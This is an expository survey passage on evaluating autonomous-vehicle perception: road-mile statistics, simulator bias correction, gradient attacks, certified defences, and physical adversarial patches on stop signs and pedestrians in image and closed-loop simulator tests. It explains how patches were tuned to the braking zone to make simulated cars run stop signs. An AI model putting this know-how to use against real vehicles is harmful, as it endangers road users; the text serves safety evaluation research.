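*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) gives the classic argument against relying on real driving alone, using the same formula with miles in place of runs. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads. Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

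This is the most favourable case, because it assumes that nobody dies during the test. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same fleet, if testers also want an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The distances are manageable for less serious events. Showing that the cars match the human rate of reported injuries takes 3.9 million miles without an injury. Larger fleets shorten the time but not the distance. Lambertenghi and colleagues add that a software change can require new evidence. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot establish safety, and they listed simulation among the methods that should supplement it.

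Road miles have no reality gap, but they are a random sample of ordinary traffic, in which attacks are rare. If one mile in 100 million contained an attack, the 275 million miles would include about three attacked miles. If the car handled all three without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate under attack would still be 63%. We would therefore learn almost nothing about how the car handles attacks from a failure-free record that took the fleet twelve years to build.

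This weakens the case against simulation as well as the case for it, because passing a physical test leaves untried attacks open just as passing a simulated one does. A physical test avoids errors caused by differences between the simulator and the road, while a simulator allows millions of attempts for the cost of a few physical ones. A statistical method can combine these advantages.

### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

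The method needs a small set of paired runs, in which testers run the same scenario in simulation and in reality. They use the simulator for the bulk of the work and the pairs to measure its bias:

estimated real rate = simulated mean + mean paired difference

The paired difference is the real result minus the simulated one, counting a failure as 1 and a pass as 0. Suppose the car fails in 10.2% of 100,000 simulated runs. In 100 paired runs, the real car fails three times where the simulated car passes, and the opposite happens once. The mean difference is 2 percentage points, so the estimated real failure rate is 12.2%. On average, this correction removes the simulator's bias, whatever its cause.

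Pairing real runs with simulated ones can make the estimated failure rate more precise. Suppose a car fails in 10% of scenarios both in reality and in simulation, but the simulation misses a real failure in 2% of scenarios and gives a false alarm in another 2%. With 100 real runs alone, the standard error (the typical size of the random error) is √(0.10 × 0.90 / 100), or 3 percentage points. The difference between the real and simulated results is +1 for a missed failure, −1 for a false alarm and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.04. With 100 pairs and enough additional simulated runs to make their error negligible, the standard error is √(0.04 / 100), or 2 percentage points. Reaching that precision with real runs alone would take 225 of them.

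The correction helps only if the paired difference varies less than the real result does. In this example, the simulated and real results have to disagree in fewer than 9% of scenarios. For a car that fails in 1% of scenarios, the limit would be just under 1%. A simulator accurate enough to help test a car that fails often may therefore not help with one that rarely fails.

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) applied this idea, which statisticians call prediction-powered inference, to a robot arm that had to pick up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. The team rebuilt each object in a simulator. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a related method in *Sim2Val*, with data from self-driving cars and a four-legged robot. Their method multiplies the simulated results by a coefficient that depends on how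 closely those results track the real ones, so a poor simulator gets little weight. In the worked example, this would reduce the standard error from 2 points to about 1.9.

| Task | Paired runs | Extra simulated runs | Correlation between real and simulated results | Gain over real runs alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car at intersections, distance to the nearest vehicle (Luo and colleagues) | 138 | 781 | 0.995 | As precise as 807 real runs |
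| Robot arm trained on one object (Badithela and colleagues) | 60 | 700 | 0.70 | Over 25% fewer real trials |
| Robot arm with a general-purpose model, four starting positions (Badithela and colleagues) | 60 | 2,100 | 0.59 | Over 20% fewer real trials |
| Four-legged robot, error in following a set speed (Luo and colleagues) | 200 | 400 | 0.07 | Almost none |
| Robot arm with the general-purpose model, three easier starting positions (Badithela and colleagues) | 60 | 2,100 | −0.05 | None |

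The result for cars is impressive but comes from favourable conditions. The simulator reconstructed each scene from the log of a real drive, and the measure was an ordinary distance between vehicles, not a rare failure. The arm in the last row performed well, with an average score of 98% in reality, and its few mistakes were unrelated to those in the simulator. The difference between its paired real and simulated scores varied about twice as much as the real score, so the extra simulations didn't help.

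The two teams also state the remaining uncertainty differently. Luo and colleagues calculate it from the variation they observe in the pairs. Badithela and colleagues object that a small set of pairs can understate this variation, and they use intervals that are valid for any sample size. The objection is most serious for rare failures. If 100 pairs show no disagreement, the observed variation is zero and the corrected estimate looks perfectly precise. But by the zero-failure bound, the verdicts might still disagree on up to 3% of scenarios, and all of these could be missed failures.

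### Sampled conditions and chosen patches

All these guarantees assume that the test scenarios are independent random draws from the conditions the machine will face. Badithela and colleagues also choose at random which scenarios to repeat in reality, as does *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), which uses the same estimator for robot manipulation. If testers instead pick the scenarios that are easiest to stage on a track, the difference they measure between simulation and reality may not apply to the other scenarios.

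The assumption is hard to meet even without an opponent. Badithela and colleagues had no large collection of real objects with matching digital models, so they took the extra simulated objects from an existing library and removed unsuitable ones. In the trials with four starting positions, the simulated arm scored 82% on the paired objects but only 77% on the extra ones. The difference may be chance, but if the library objects were harder, the corrected estimate is several points too low. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that real test data tend to over-represent interesting or dangerous situations, and that their method covers only average performance and may miss safety problems that don't show up in the average.

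An attack only partly breaks the assumption. In the stop-sign threat model, the attacker chooses the patch, but nobody chooses the cloud cover or the car's exact position in the lane when it arrives. For a given patch, the failure rate over these conditions is an ordinary average. Testers can simulate many thousands of approaches to the patched sign, drive a few dozen real ones with the printed patch, and correct the simulated rate as before. This gives a sound estimate of how well that patch works on the real car.

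The attacker, however, will use the best patch available, so testers need to know the highest failure rate over all possible patches. For a fixed list of 20 patches, showing with 95% confidence that every patch causes failure less than 5% of the time takes 117 clean runs per patch, or 2,340 in total, compared with 59 for a single patch tested alone. That many runs is easy in a simulator but expensive on a track. The result doesn't cover any other patch an attacker might print.

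Testers cannot measure the simulator's bias once and reuse it for every attack. A correction measured on ordinary traffic describes how the simulator renders ordinary signs. A patch found by searching in the simulator may depend on the colours or angles that the simulator gets wrong, so the difference between its paired simulated and real results can be much larger. The correction for one patch may also be wrong for the next, so testers who change the patch need new pairs. If they picked the patch because it did well in simulation, they should estimate its success from fresh simulated runs, because the runs they used to pick it will overstate how well it works.

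## Tests on recorded images

Robustness tests on recorded images require the least equipment, since they need no vehicle or simulator. Researchers take a set of labelled pictures, search for a change to each one that causes an error, and count how many the model still gets right. The fraction it gets right under attack is called robust accuracy, as opposed to clean accuracy, which is measured on the unaltered pictures. One computer can run the test, and other teams can repeat it with the same pictures and attack, which makes it easy to compare models.

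### How a gradient attack works

The usual test lets the attacker change every pixel value by at most ε. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) looks for a damaging change in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. Its sign is +1 where raising a value increases the loss and −1 where lowering it does. The attack moves every value by the full ε in that direction.

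A simple model shows why such small changes can matter. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 values. Suppose the model multiplies each value by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. If ε is 8/255, or about 0.03, an attacker who raises each value with a positive weight by ε and lowers each value with a negative weight by ε shifts the total by 0.96. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the changes cancel and the typical shift is only 0.017.

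In a real network, the harmful direction changes as the picture changes. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps:

1. Start from the original picture, or from a random point within the limit.
2. Compute the gradient at the current picture.
3. Move each value a small distance in the harmful direction.
4. Bring back any value that has moved more than ε from the original or left the range from black to white.
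5. Repeat from step 2, often 20 or 100 times.

A successful attack shows that the model is vulnerable on that image. Other attacks might succeed where one fails, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true figure.

### Broken defences and stronger attacks

Some defences raised the measured score by disabling the attack, without making the model more robust. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to one of a few levels before the network sees it. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But changes that push pixels across a rounding threshold can still fool the network. An attacker can find them by computing the gradient as if the rounding weren't there, or by using a method that needs no gradient.

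AutoAttack, now the standard suite, combines four attacks to make such mistakes less likely. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size and use different loss functions. The third seeks the smallest change that alters the label, and the fourth tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help the attack. A picture counts towards robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, reports that the suite's developers re-tested more than 50 defended models and found that many papers had overstated robustness by over ten percentage points.

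Some defences gave little or no protection. In late 2020 the main public leaderboard, RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, listed four whose robust accuracy under AutoAttack was between 0% and 1.35%, compared with 0% for an undefended model. Two of the four had appeared at leading conferences.

Even AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks, and a developer can build a defence that happens to stop them all. An adaptive attack is designed to beat a particular defence, using knowledge of how it works. *RobustBench*, the paper behind the leaderboard, invites outsiders to submit such attacks so that defences don't become tailored to AutoAttack. Adaptive attacks take a lot of time and can't be standardised, so a leaderboard can't require one for every entry. Researchers now commonly report several scores. For example, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation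 Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) gives clean accuracy and results under FGSM, PGD with two different numbers of steps, another gradient attack and AutoAttack.

### Adversarial training and current scores

The defence that has held up best is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model throughout its training:

minimise, over the model's parameters, the average over (x, y) of max L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

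The inner maximization is the attack, usually a few steps of PGD on each training picture. The developer then adjusts the parameters so that the model gets the attacked picture right, and repeats this with new attacks. With ten PGD steps, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as usual. The method does not prove that the model resists changes that the training attack failed to find.

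On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, the best-known early version of adversarial training (2018) scored 44.04% under AutoAttack with a limit of 8/255. The best model in late 2020 scored 65.87%. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, gives the leading results as of July 2026:

| Pictures and allowed change | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, each value by up to 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
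| CIFAR-10, total length up to 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), each value by up to 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes of larger photographs), each value by up to 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

After years of work on the most popular benchmark, the best listed model still fails on about a quarter of the pictures when they are changed in a way that people can hardly see. The leaderboard's newest model dates from 2024, so better models may exist that nobody has submitted. None of these sets consists of road scenes.

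Defenses also reduce accuracy on clean images. Bunzel compared defended models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design and found average losses of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. By Raff and colleagues' formula, a defense that lowers accuracy from 95% to 91.5% is beneficial only if more than 3.7% of inputs are attacks.

### Certificates for small changes

A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the model's answer for a given picture. Certified accuracy is the share of pictures for which the model's answer is correct and has such a proof. Robust accuracy cannot be lower than this share, even against future attacks within the threat model.

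Randomised smoothing is a widely used way to obtain such proofs. It adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ the probability of the top label and p₂ that of the runner-up. The answer cannot change if the length of the attacker's change is less than R:

R = (σ / 2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

The length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. The formula works because changing the picture shifts all its noisy copies by the same amount. If the shift is short compared with the noise, the distributions of old and new copies overlap so much that the top label must remain the most common.

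Suppose that σ is 0.5, the top label has probability 0.99, and one other label has the remaining 0.01. Then R is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16. If an attacker puts a colour sticker of 50 by 50 pixels into the picture, it covers 7,500 values. Shifting each value by 0.5 makes a change of length 0.5 × √7,500, or about 43, which is 37 times the certified length. A sticker that shifts each value by 0.5 would fall within the certificate only if it covered a single pixel.

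More computation barely helps. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the zero-failure bound shows only that the label's probability is at least 99.997%, which raises R to about 2.0. More noise doesn't solve the problem either, because with the original probabilities σ would have to be almost 19 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and no picture would be recognisable. The certificate is valid for slight pixel changes, but it doesn't cover an attacker who prints a sticker.

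### Certificates for patches

Other certificates limit the size of the patch and allow any colours inside it. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applies one such method, PatchCleanser, to German traffic signs. PatchCleanser blacks out part of the picture with a square mask, which it tries in 36 overlapping positions so that at least one mask hides the whole patch, wherever it is. If the labels under all 36 masks agree, the method returns that label. If they disagree, it takes each masked picture whose label is in the minority and adds a second mask, again in every position. It returns the majority label unless one of these pictures keeps its minority label under every second mask, in which case it returns that label.

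To certify a picture, the tester runs the classifier on the clean version under all 666 single masks and pairs of masks. If every label is correct, no patch that fits inside a mask can change the final answer. When a mask covers the patch, the attacked picture is identical to the clean picture under the same mask, so its label is correct and stays correct under any second mask. If some other mask gives a wrong label, that label can't become the final answer, because one of the second masks will cover the patch and restore the correct label.

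With ordinary classifiers, the method certified only 1.7% to 4.8% of 2,000 test pictures. A mask in the middle of a speed-limit sign hides the digits, so signs for 30, 50 and 80 look alike. Saxena and colleagues raised the certified share to between 53.5% and 60.0% by training the classifiers on masked pictures. The better classifier also labeled 85.7% of pictures correctly with actual digital patches applied, but the team had designed those patches against the undefended model. The certified 60% is the safer figure because it also holds against an adaptive attacker.

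The guarantee covers one square patch of up to 2.4% of the picture. If a 36-inch stop sign filled the picture, the largest patch covered would be less than six inches wide. The proof doesn't cover a larger patch or two patches far apart. *CertMask* (2025), which improves on PatchCleanser's choice of masks, tests patches of up to 3% of the picture. The proof also assumes a clean picture with a known label, which a car on the road doesn't have. *MRCert* (2026) claims to be the first masking method that can certify the recovered label of a picture that already contains a patch.

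### Patches in real driving photographs

In *REAP*, Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) built a benchmark to measure how often a patch would work in a street scene, which a certificate for a cropped sign doesn't show. It uses 8,433 street photographs containing 14,651 signs. For each sign, they measured how its outline was tilted and how its brightness and contrast compared with those of a standard image of the same sign. A program uses these measurements to give a digital patch the same perspective and lighting as the sign.

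The team checked the method on 44 pairs of photographs, each pair showing a real sign with and without a printed patch. The rendered colours differed from the photographed ones by about 0.11, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1. This was the smallest error of the eight lighting methods they tried, but it is still more than three times the 8/255 by which an attacker may change a pixel value on CIFAR-10.

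They then attacked three detectors and an adversarially trained version of each. The attacker had full access to the detector and made one patch for each type of sign. For comparison, the team also used a common method from earlier research, pasting computer-drawn signs with patches onto background photographs and rotating the signs by up to 15 degrees. The table shows the attack success rate, here the share of signs that the detector found without the patch but missed or mislabelled with it. A small patch is 10 by 10 inches, and a large one is a pair of patches, each 10 by 20 inches.

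| Detector | Small patch, drawn signs | Small patch, real signs | Large patch, drawn signs | Large patch, real signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% | 99.6% | 82.0% |
| YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% | 100% | 86.1% |
| DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% | 96.4% | 83.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, adversarially trained | 43.9% | 5.1% | 98.8% | 53.6% |
| YOLOF, adversarially trained | 73.4% | 12.7% | 98.9% | 64.3% |
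| DINO, adversarially trained | 22.6% | 0.1% | 52.7% | 4.3% |

The simple test overstated the attack's success rate in every row, by up to 61 percentage points. Without a patch, the detectors missed about the same share of drawn and real signs, so the drawn signs weren't harder to recognise. Lighting accounts for much of the difference. When Hingun and colleagues left out the lighting correction but kept the real signs, the success rate rose by 23 points for YOLOF and 14 for Faster R-CNN, because the patches looked brighter than they would on the street.

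Hingun and colleagues conclude that results on drawn signs don't predict results on real ones. This is convincing for individual types of sign, where they found no clear relationship between the two rates. It is less convincing for choosing between detectors, because in both tests adversarially trained DINO was the most resistant and each detector did better with adversarial training than without it.

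They also conclude that patches are a smaller threat than researchers had believed, but this depends on patch size. Large patches, about as big as those in earlier physical demonstrations, still defeated the ordinary detectors on more than 80% of signs. Even the small patch is wider than the patch certificate allows.

The low success rates against the trained detectors are encouraging, and the team checked whether the attacks were too weak. Making a separate patch for each sign raised the success rate against trained Faster R-CNN from 5.1% to 16.0%, and against trained DINO from 0.1% to 2.7%. The team still calls its conclusion tentative. It estimates that the training lowers detection quality on clean pictures by about five points, although the trained detectors did at least as well as the ordinary ones in a version of the benchmark with 100 types of sign.

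### Photographs of printed patches

Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) built the *APRICOT* dataset from photographs, without any rendering. They printed 60 patches about ten inches wide, and 20 volunteers photographed them with phones in public places, producing 1,011 pictures. The patches were appearing attacks, each designed to make one of three detectors report an object that was not there, such as a person or a suitcase. *Segment and Complete* (2021) later added exact outlines of the patches to the data.

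When the team digitally pasted the patches into photographs, the detectors they were designed for reported the intended object in 23% to 50% of cases. When it printed the patches and photographed them, the rate was 3% to 17%. But the photographed patches filled only about 2% of the picture, compared with 5% to 25% for the pasted ones, so their smaller size may also have contributed to the drop.

Comparing only patches that filled less than a tenth of the picture changes the result. Faster R-CNN then detected the intended object in 7% of pasted cases and 15% of photographed ones. For the other two detectors, both rates were 5% or lower. The rate of false detections of any kind did fall for Faster R-CNN, from 80% with pasted patches to 41% with photographed ones. Many false detections were square patches labelled as kites or round patches labelled as doughnuts. APRICOT therefore confirms that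 printed patches can work outside a laboratory, but it doesn't isolate how much printing weakens them.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a larger successor, tested 11 defences for detectors that look for people. Its 94,000 test images were made by pasting 94 patches into pictures. Under hiding attacks, undefended detectors averaged 31% on average precision, a score that rises with objects found and falls with false detections. The best defence raised this to 77%. Another did nearly as well but took about 30 seconds per picture, far too long for a moving car. Adaptive attacks got past many of the defences.

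Zheng and colleagues also took 540 pictures of printed patches at distances of up to nine metres. The attacks weakened with distance, and average precision rose from 60% at close range to 85% at nine metres. The stop-sign attacker described earlier would need a patch that works from 42 metres.

### Single pictures and a moving car

Pasting a patch into a finished photograph leaves out some of the camera's effects. A printed patch would have affected the exposure, and motion blur and image compression would have changed how it looked. APRICOT includes these effects for phones held by pedestrians, but a car's camera has a different lens, moves faster and often sits behind a windscreen.

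Separate pictures also don't show the order in which errors occur. The 39% success rate of REAP's small patch against ordinary Faster R-CNN could mean that about four patched signs in ten stay hidden throughout a car's approach. It could also mean that every sign disappears in a random 39% of frames, in which case a tracker would bridge most of the gaps. The score fits both cases because each photograph records only one distance, angle and lighting condition. Yuan and Zhang (2026) try to overcome this limitation in *AdvScene* by reconstructing real scenes in three dimensions.

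Recorded video can supply the missing order of frames, but the test remains open-loop, so it can't show whether the car would stop.

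## Tests in driving simulators

Driving simulators add what recorded images lack, the car's response, so each run ends in an event such as a stop or a collision.

Driving simulators let researchers study crashes without hurting anyone. In one experiment by Wang and colleagues, a virtual car approached a pedestrian wearing a T-shirt with an adversarial pattern and hit the pedestrian in 116 of 180 runs. On a test track, the team would have needed a supply of dummies and an expendable car.

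Testers can also change one factor and hold the rest fixed. Wang and colleagues tried one patch with three tracker settings and two braking strengths while keeping the detection rates the same. An outsider could hardly do this with a manufacturer's closed system. Simulators also provide conditions that a set of recordings may not contain. In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) worked with road recordings that showed only sunny weather, and used a simulator to add rain, snow and fog. The simulator computed the correct steering angle for each picture, so nobody had to record or label the angles by hand.

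Ul Haq and colleagues needed about 350 hours to simulate just over 700 scenarios, or roughly half an hour each. But simulations can run day and night and on several computers at once. Shen and colleagues consider simulators better than real vehicles in cost, safety, flexibility, speed and reproducibility, and worse only in fidelity.

They add that a practical attack should survive a change of surroundings, so it ought to work in a simulator too. This is a fair test of an attack claimed to be robust. When a car passes the test, that is weaker evidence that the car is safe, because an attacker needs the pattern to work only in the real world.

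### How a simulated attack runs

The platform that Shen and colleagues built for such tests, called PASS, shows the usual procedure:

1. The testers choose a road, a speed, the light and the weather, and put the virtual car at its starting point.
2. They load the adversarial pattern into the scene, for example as a new surface for a stop sign.
3. The simulator draws the camera picture, and the detector processes it.
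4. The tracker updates its list of objects. If it holds a stop sign that is within braking distance, the planner slows the car, and the controller works the brakes.
5. The simulator moves the car and draws the next picture. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the car has stopped or driven on.
6. The platform records whether the car stopped, whether it crossed the line and by how far. It also counts the frames in which the detector missed the sign.

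PASS runs detection, tracking and planning 20 times per second and control 100 times per second. Testers need to repeat the procedure with an unaltered sign, because if the car fails to stop there too, they can't attribute the failure to the patch.

In step 3, the testers can instead measure separately how often the pattern defeats the detector, and then delete detections from the simulated drive at that rate rather than drawing the pattern. The result then doesn't depend on the simulator's graphics, but it does depend on how well the measured rates match those that occur when a real car approaches the pattern.

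### Published attacks in a closed loop

Wang and colleagues used this second method in 2023. Other researchers had published several patches that hid stop signs from detectors, but they had measured success only frame by frame. Wang and colleagues tested five combinations of attack and detector, drawn from three attack methods and four detectors.

They printed the signs at full size and filmed them outdoors with a phone on sunny days, at distances from 45 metres down to 4. They calculated the detection rate for each of nine distance bands from at least 400 frames. The simulated drives ran in SVL, a simulator for testing driving software, with a tracker, a planner from Apollo and standard controllers.

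| Attack | Detector | Frames missed, average of nine bands | Frames missed at 15–20 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Physical Perturbations | YOLOv2 | 71.2% | 65.4% |
| Seeing Isn't Believing | YOLOv3 | 53.1% | 9.6% |
| Fooling the Eyes | YOLOv3 | 53.3% | 12.7% |
| Fooling the Eyes | YOLOv5 | 41.0% | 0.3% |
| Seeing Isn't Believing | Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 0% |

The average attack success rate per frame was about 45%. Yet the car never crossed the line at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour, in ten runs per setting. (By the zero-failure bound, ten clean runs still allow a failure rate of up to 26%.)

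The averages measure the danger poorly because they weight all distances equally. At 30 miles per hour, the stretch just before the braking point at 15 metres is the one that matters. Against the attack in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, YOLOv3 still found the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. The car covers that distance in 0.37 seconds, which gives the detector about four frames at an assumed 10 frames per second. A single detection is enough to maintain an existing track, and if the frames are independent, the chance of missing the sign in all four is 0.096⁴, or slightly under 0.01%.

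Most of the attacks' success came at long range, where hiding the sign achieves little. The 71.2% for YOLOv2 is especially misleading, because this detector never found the unaltered sign beyond 20 metres. Averaged over the same nine bands, it missed the unaltered sign in 66.4% of frames, so the patch added less than five percentage points.

The experiment also has weaknesses that favour the car. The team deleted detections at random, frame by frame, whereas real misses tend to come in clusters. If detection always succeeded or failed together in the four frames between 15 and 20 metres, the chance of missing the sign in all four would be 9.6% instead of 0.01%. One attack hardly worked, perhaps because the team's copy of Faster R-CNN differed from the one the patch was made for. None of the original teams had supplied source code, although Wang and colleagues came close to the published success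 rate for Robust Physical Perturbations (61.0%, compared with 63.5%).

### A patch designed for the braking zone

Wang and colleagues then used the closed loop to improve the attacks. Attack designers compute a patch by trying it on signs that appear at many sizes in the image, and earlier teams had chosen these sizes uniformly. In the frames recorded by a moving car, small sizes are more common than large ones. A sign of width L at distance D appears with width s = fL/D, where f is the focal length of the camera. A car at constant speed covers each metre in the same time, so the share of frames in which the sign has size s is proportional to 1/s².

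Suppose a sign is 25 pixels wide at 40 metres, 50 at 20 metres and 100 at 10 metres. A car approaching at constant speed records twice as many frames with the sign in the 25-to-50-pixel range as in the 50-to-100 range. Sampling sizes uniformly instead gives the 50-to-100 range twice the weight.

The first change was to sample sizes in the proportions in which they appear from a moving car. The second was to use only the sizes seen at distances that affect the outcome, from the point where the detector starts to find an unaltered sign to the last point where the car can still stop. A narrower range makes the patch easier to optimise. In a test with simulated pictures, a patch designed for a wide range of sizes hid the sign in 1% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, while one designed for a narrow range hid it in 81%.

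The team printed the new patches, filmed them outdoors and repeated the simulated drives. The table shows the share of runs in which the car crossed the line.

| Detector and speed | Original attack | New size distribution only | New distance range only | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2, 25 mph | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| YOLOv3, 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| YOLOv3, 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 30% | 100% |
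| YOLOv5, 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| YOLOv5, 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| YOLOv5, 35 mph | 0% | 30% | 40% | 100% |

Both changes together raised the violation rate from zero to around 70% on average. The 10% in the fourth row also required smoothing the pattern. At 25 miles per hour the car can brake later, so the patch has to work at closer range, where the sign appears larger and is harder to hide.

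The table leaves out YOLOv2 at 30 and 35 miles per hour and YOLOv3 at 35 because Wang and colleagues included only settings in which the car always stopped for an unaltered sign. These exclusions are hard to reconcile with their earlier results, which list no violations with unaltered signs at any speed. Excluding YOLOv2 makes sense because it detects nothing beyond 20 metres, about the distance the car needs to stop from 35 miles per hour.

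The redesigned patch for YOLOv5 also worked with other trackers. Across three tracker settings and two braking strengths at 35 miles per hour, it caused violations in about 98% of runs, compared with 18% for the original attack. The original attack caused violations only when the car braked gently.

The pedestrian experiment is another reason not to generalise from the stop-sign results. An adversarial T-shirt that other researchers had designed without considering braking led to collisions in 47% of runs, and a redesigned one in 82%. The original pattern happened to work at distances that matter for braking, hiding the pedestrian from YOLOv2 in 86% of frames between 15 and 20 metres.

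These results are strong evidence of how detection errors pass through a tracker and a planner, but weaker evidence of what would happen in a real car, because the attacker had full access to the detector and a phone replaced the car's camera. Wang and colleagues say the effect on real driving systems is unclear and recommend testing commercial ones.

### Speed, light and weather

Shen and colleagues had reached a similar result in 2022 with PASS, but they rendered two of their three attacks in the simulator. They tested 45 combinations of five speeds from 10 to 30 miles per hour, three lighting conditions and three weather conditions. For the third attack, Seeing Isn't Believing, they used the published detection rates because they couldn't reproduce the patch.

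Only one attack, ShapeShifter, ever made the car cross the line, and only at 10 miles per hour. At that speed it succeeded in every run with two of the three versions of the driving system. The third version combined the detector's output with a stored map of signs, and the car stopped. (Some production cars may also remember a sign for longer than these trackers do.)

In the 10-mile-per-hour runs where the car failed to stop, the detector missed the sign in about 91% of frames within 10 metres. At higher speeds it missed the sign in more than 99% of frames within that distance, yet the car always stopped. The tracker dropped a sign only after 40 consecutive misses, which take two seconds. A car travels 9 metres in that time at 10 miles per hour and 22 metres at 25, so the patch has to hide the sign over a much longer distance at higher speeds.

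Shen and colleagues also calculated the best success rate over any 50 consecutive frames, to capture sustained misses. ShapeShifter scored close to 100% at every speed, so this measure didn't predict the outcome either. A long run of misses does little to help the attacker if it starts after the car has committed to stopping.

Light and weather made almost no difference to ShapeShifter. At 25 miles per hour, the share of frames missed within 30 metres stayed between 66% and 70% in sun, cloud and rain, and at sunrise, noon and sunset. The patch may be that robust, or the simulated weather may have changed its colours too little. Lighting did matter in REAP, the benchmark of real street signs, where the lighting correction changed success rates by 14 to 23 percentage points.

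*PASS* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition on the same platform in which teams designed a pattern for the side of a truck to make a simulated car crash into it. One entry hid the truck from the detector in over 60% of frames but failed because the tracker kept following the truck through the frames the detector missed. A few entries did cause collisions. The car therefore doesn't always pass closed-loop tests in simulation, and the result depends greatly on whether the attackers design for the loop or for single frames.

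Newer platforms cover more kinds of system. *MetAdv* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a platform based on CARLA that includes 23 digital and 10 physical attacks. It accepts modular systems, end-to-end networks and driving models based on language models. The same interface can connect to physical hardware and to vehicles, including five commercial makes or models such as the Tesla Model 3 and Y.

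MetAdv also generates dangerous traffic. A language model identifies a road user in an ordinary scene whose behaviour could threaten the car, and the platform then adds vehicles on risky paths to make a collision more likely. For camouflage attacks, the platform draws the attacked surface with a differentiable renderer and the background with CARLA's own renderer. The differentiable renderer lets a program calculate how each change to the pattern alters the picture. This makes the search for a pattern efficient, but an error in that renderer can affect the pattern it produces. The three-page paper describes what the platform can test and reports no robustness results.

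### Image tests and closed-loop tests

Image tests exaggerated the danger in the stop-sign experiments, but they understated it in a study by Ul Haq and colleagues that involved no attacker. The researchers tested three end-to-end networks, Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda, which turn camera pictures into steering angles. For each of 90 random scenarios in PreScan, a commercial simulator, they ran an offline test on a fixed series of pictures and an online test in which the network steered the car.

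A network passed the offline test if its average steering error stayed below 2.5 degrees, and the online test if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane centre. The team chose these limits to match each other. At 30 kilometres per hour, a car whose direction is off by 2.5 degrees drifts about a metre sideways in 2.7 seconds, the team's cautious estimate of a driver's reaction time.

| Network | Passed both | Passed offline, failed online | Failed offline, passed online | Failed both | Disagreement |
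|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 | 45.5% |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 | 63.3% |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 | 60.0% |

Nearly all the disagreements were failures that the offline test missed. In one scenario, the network's error was below one degree in every picture, but the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the lane centre because small errors in the same direction had added up. An offline test can't reveal this because the recorded pictures don't change as the car drifts.

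An offline failure reliably predicted an online one, since 74 of the 76 offline failures also occurred online. But the networks also failed online in 77% of the scenarios they had passed offline, compared with 83% of all scenarios, so an offline pass gave little assurance. These high failure rates limit how far the result extends. The networks came from a public competition, and their developers had trained them on recorded drives, not on simulated snow. More capable networks would fail online in fewer scenarios, leaving fewer failures for the offline test to miss.

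Ul Haq and colleagues looked for conditions under which offline and online testing agree, so that some online tests could be skipped. No condition they found predicted agreement with a probability above 71%. They concluded that offline results couldn't reduce the number of online tests needed in practice.

Per-frame scores overstate the risk in one set of experiments and understate it in the other because the systems process errors differently. A tracker retains a sign through frames in which the detector misses it, so isolated errors disappear. A steering network without such a filter passes each error on to the wheels, and the errors add up in the car's position. We therefore can't convert a per-frame score into a risk of collision by applying a standard discount, since the components that follow the network determine whether the estimate should be lowered or raised.

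### Different simulators

Researchers who replace image tests with simulated drives must choose a simulator. *Towards a Review on Simulated ADAS AD Testing*, a 2023 review, counted 181 driving simulators in the literature. The experiments in this section used different simulators (SVL, PreScan and CARLA), so their failure rates are hard to compare even when the scenarios look similar.

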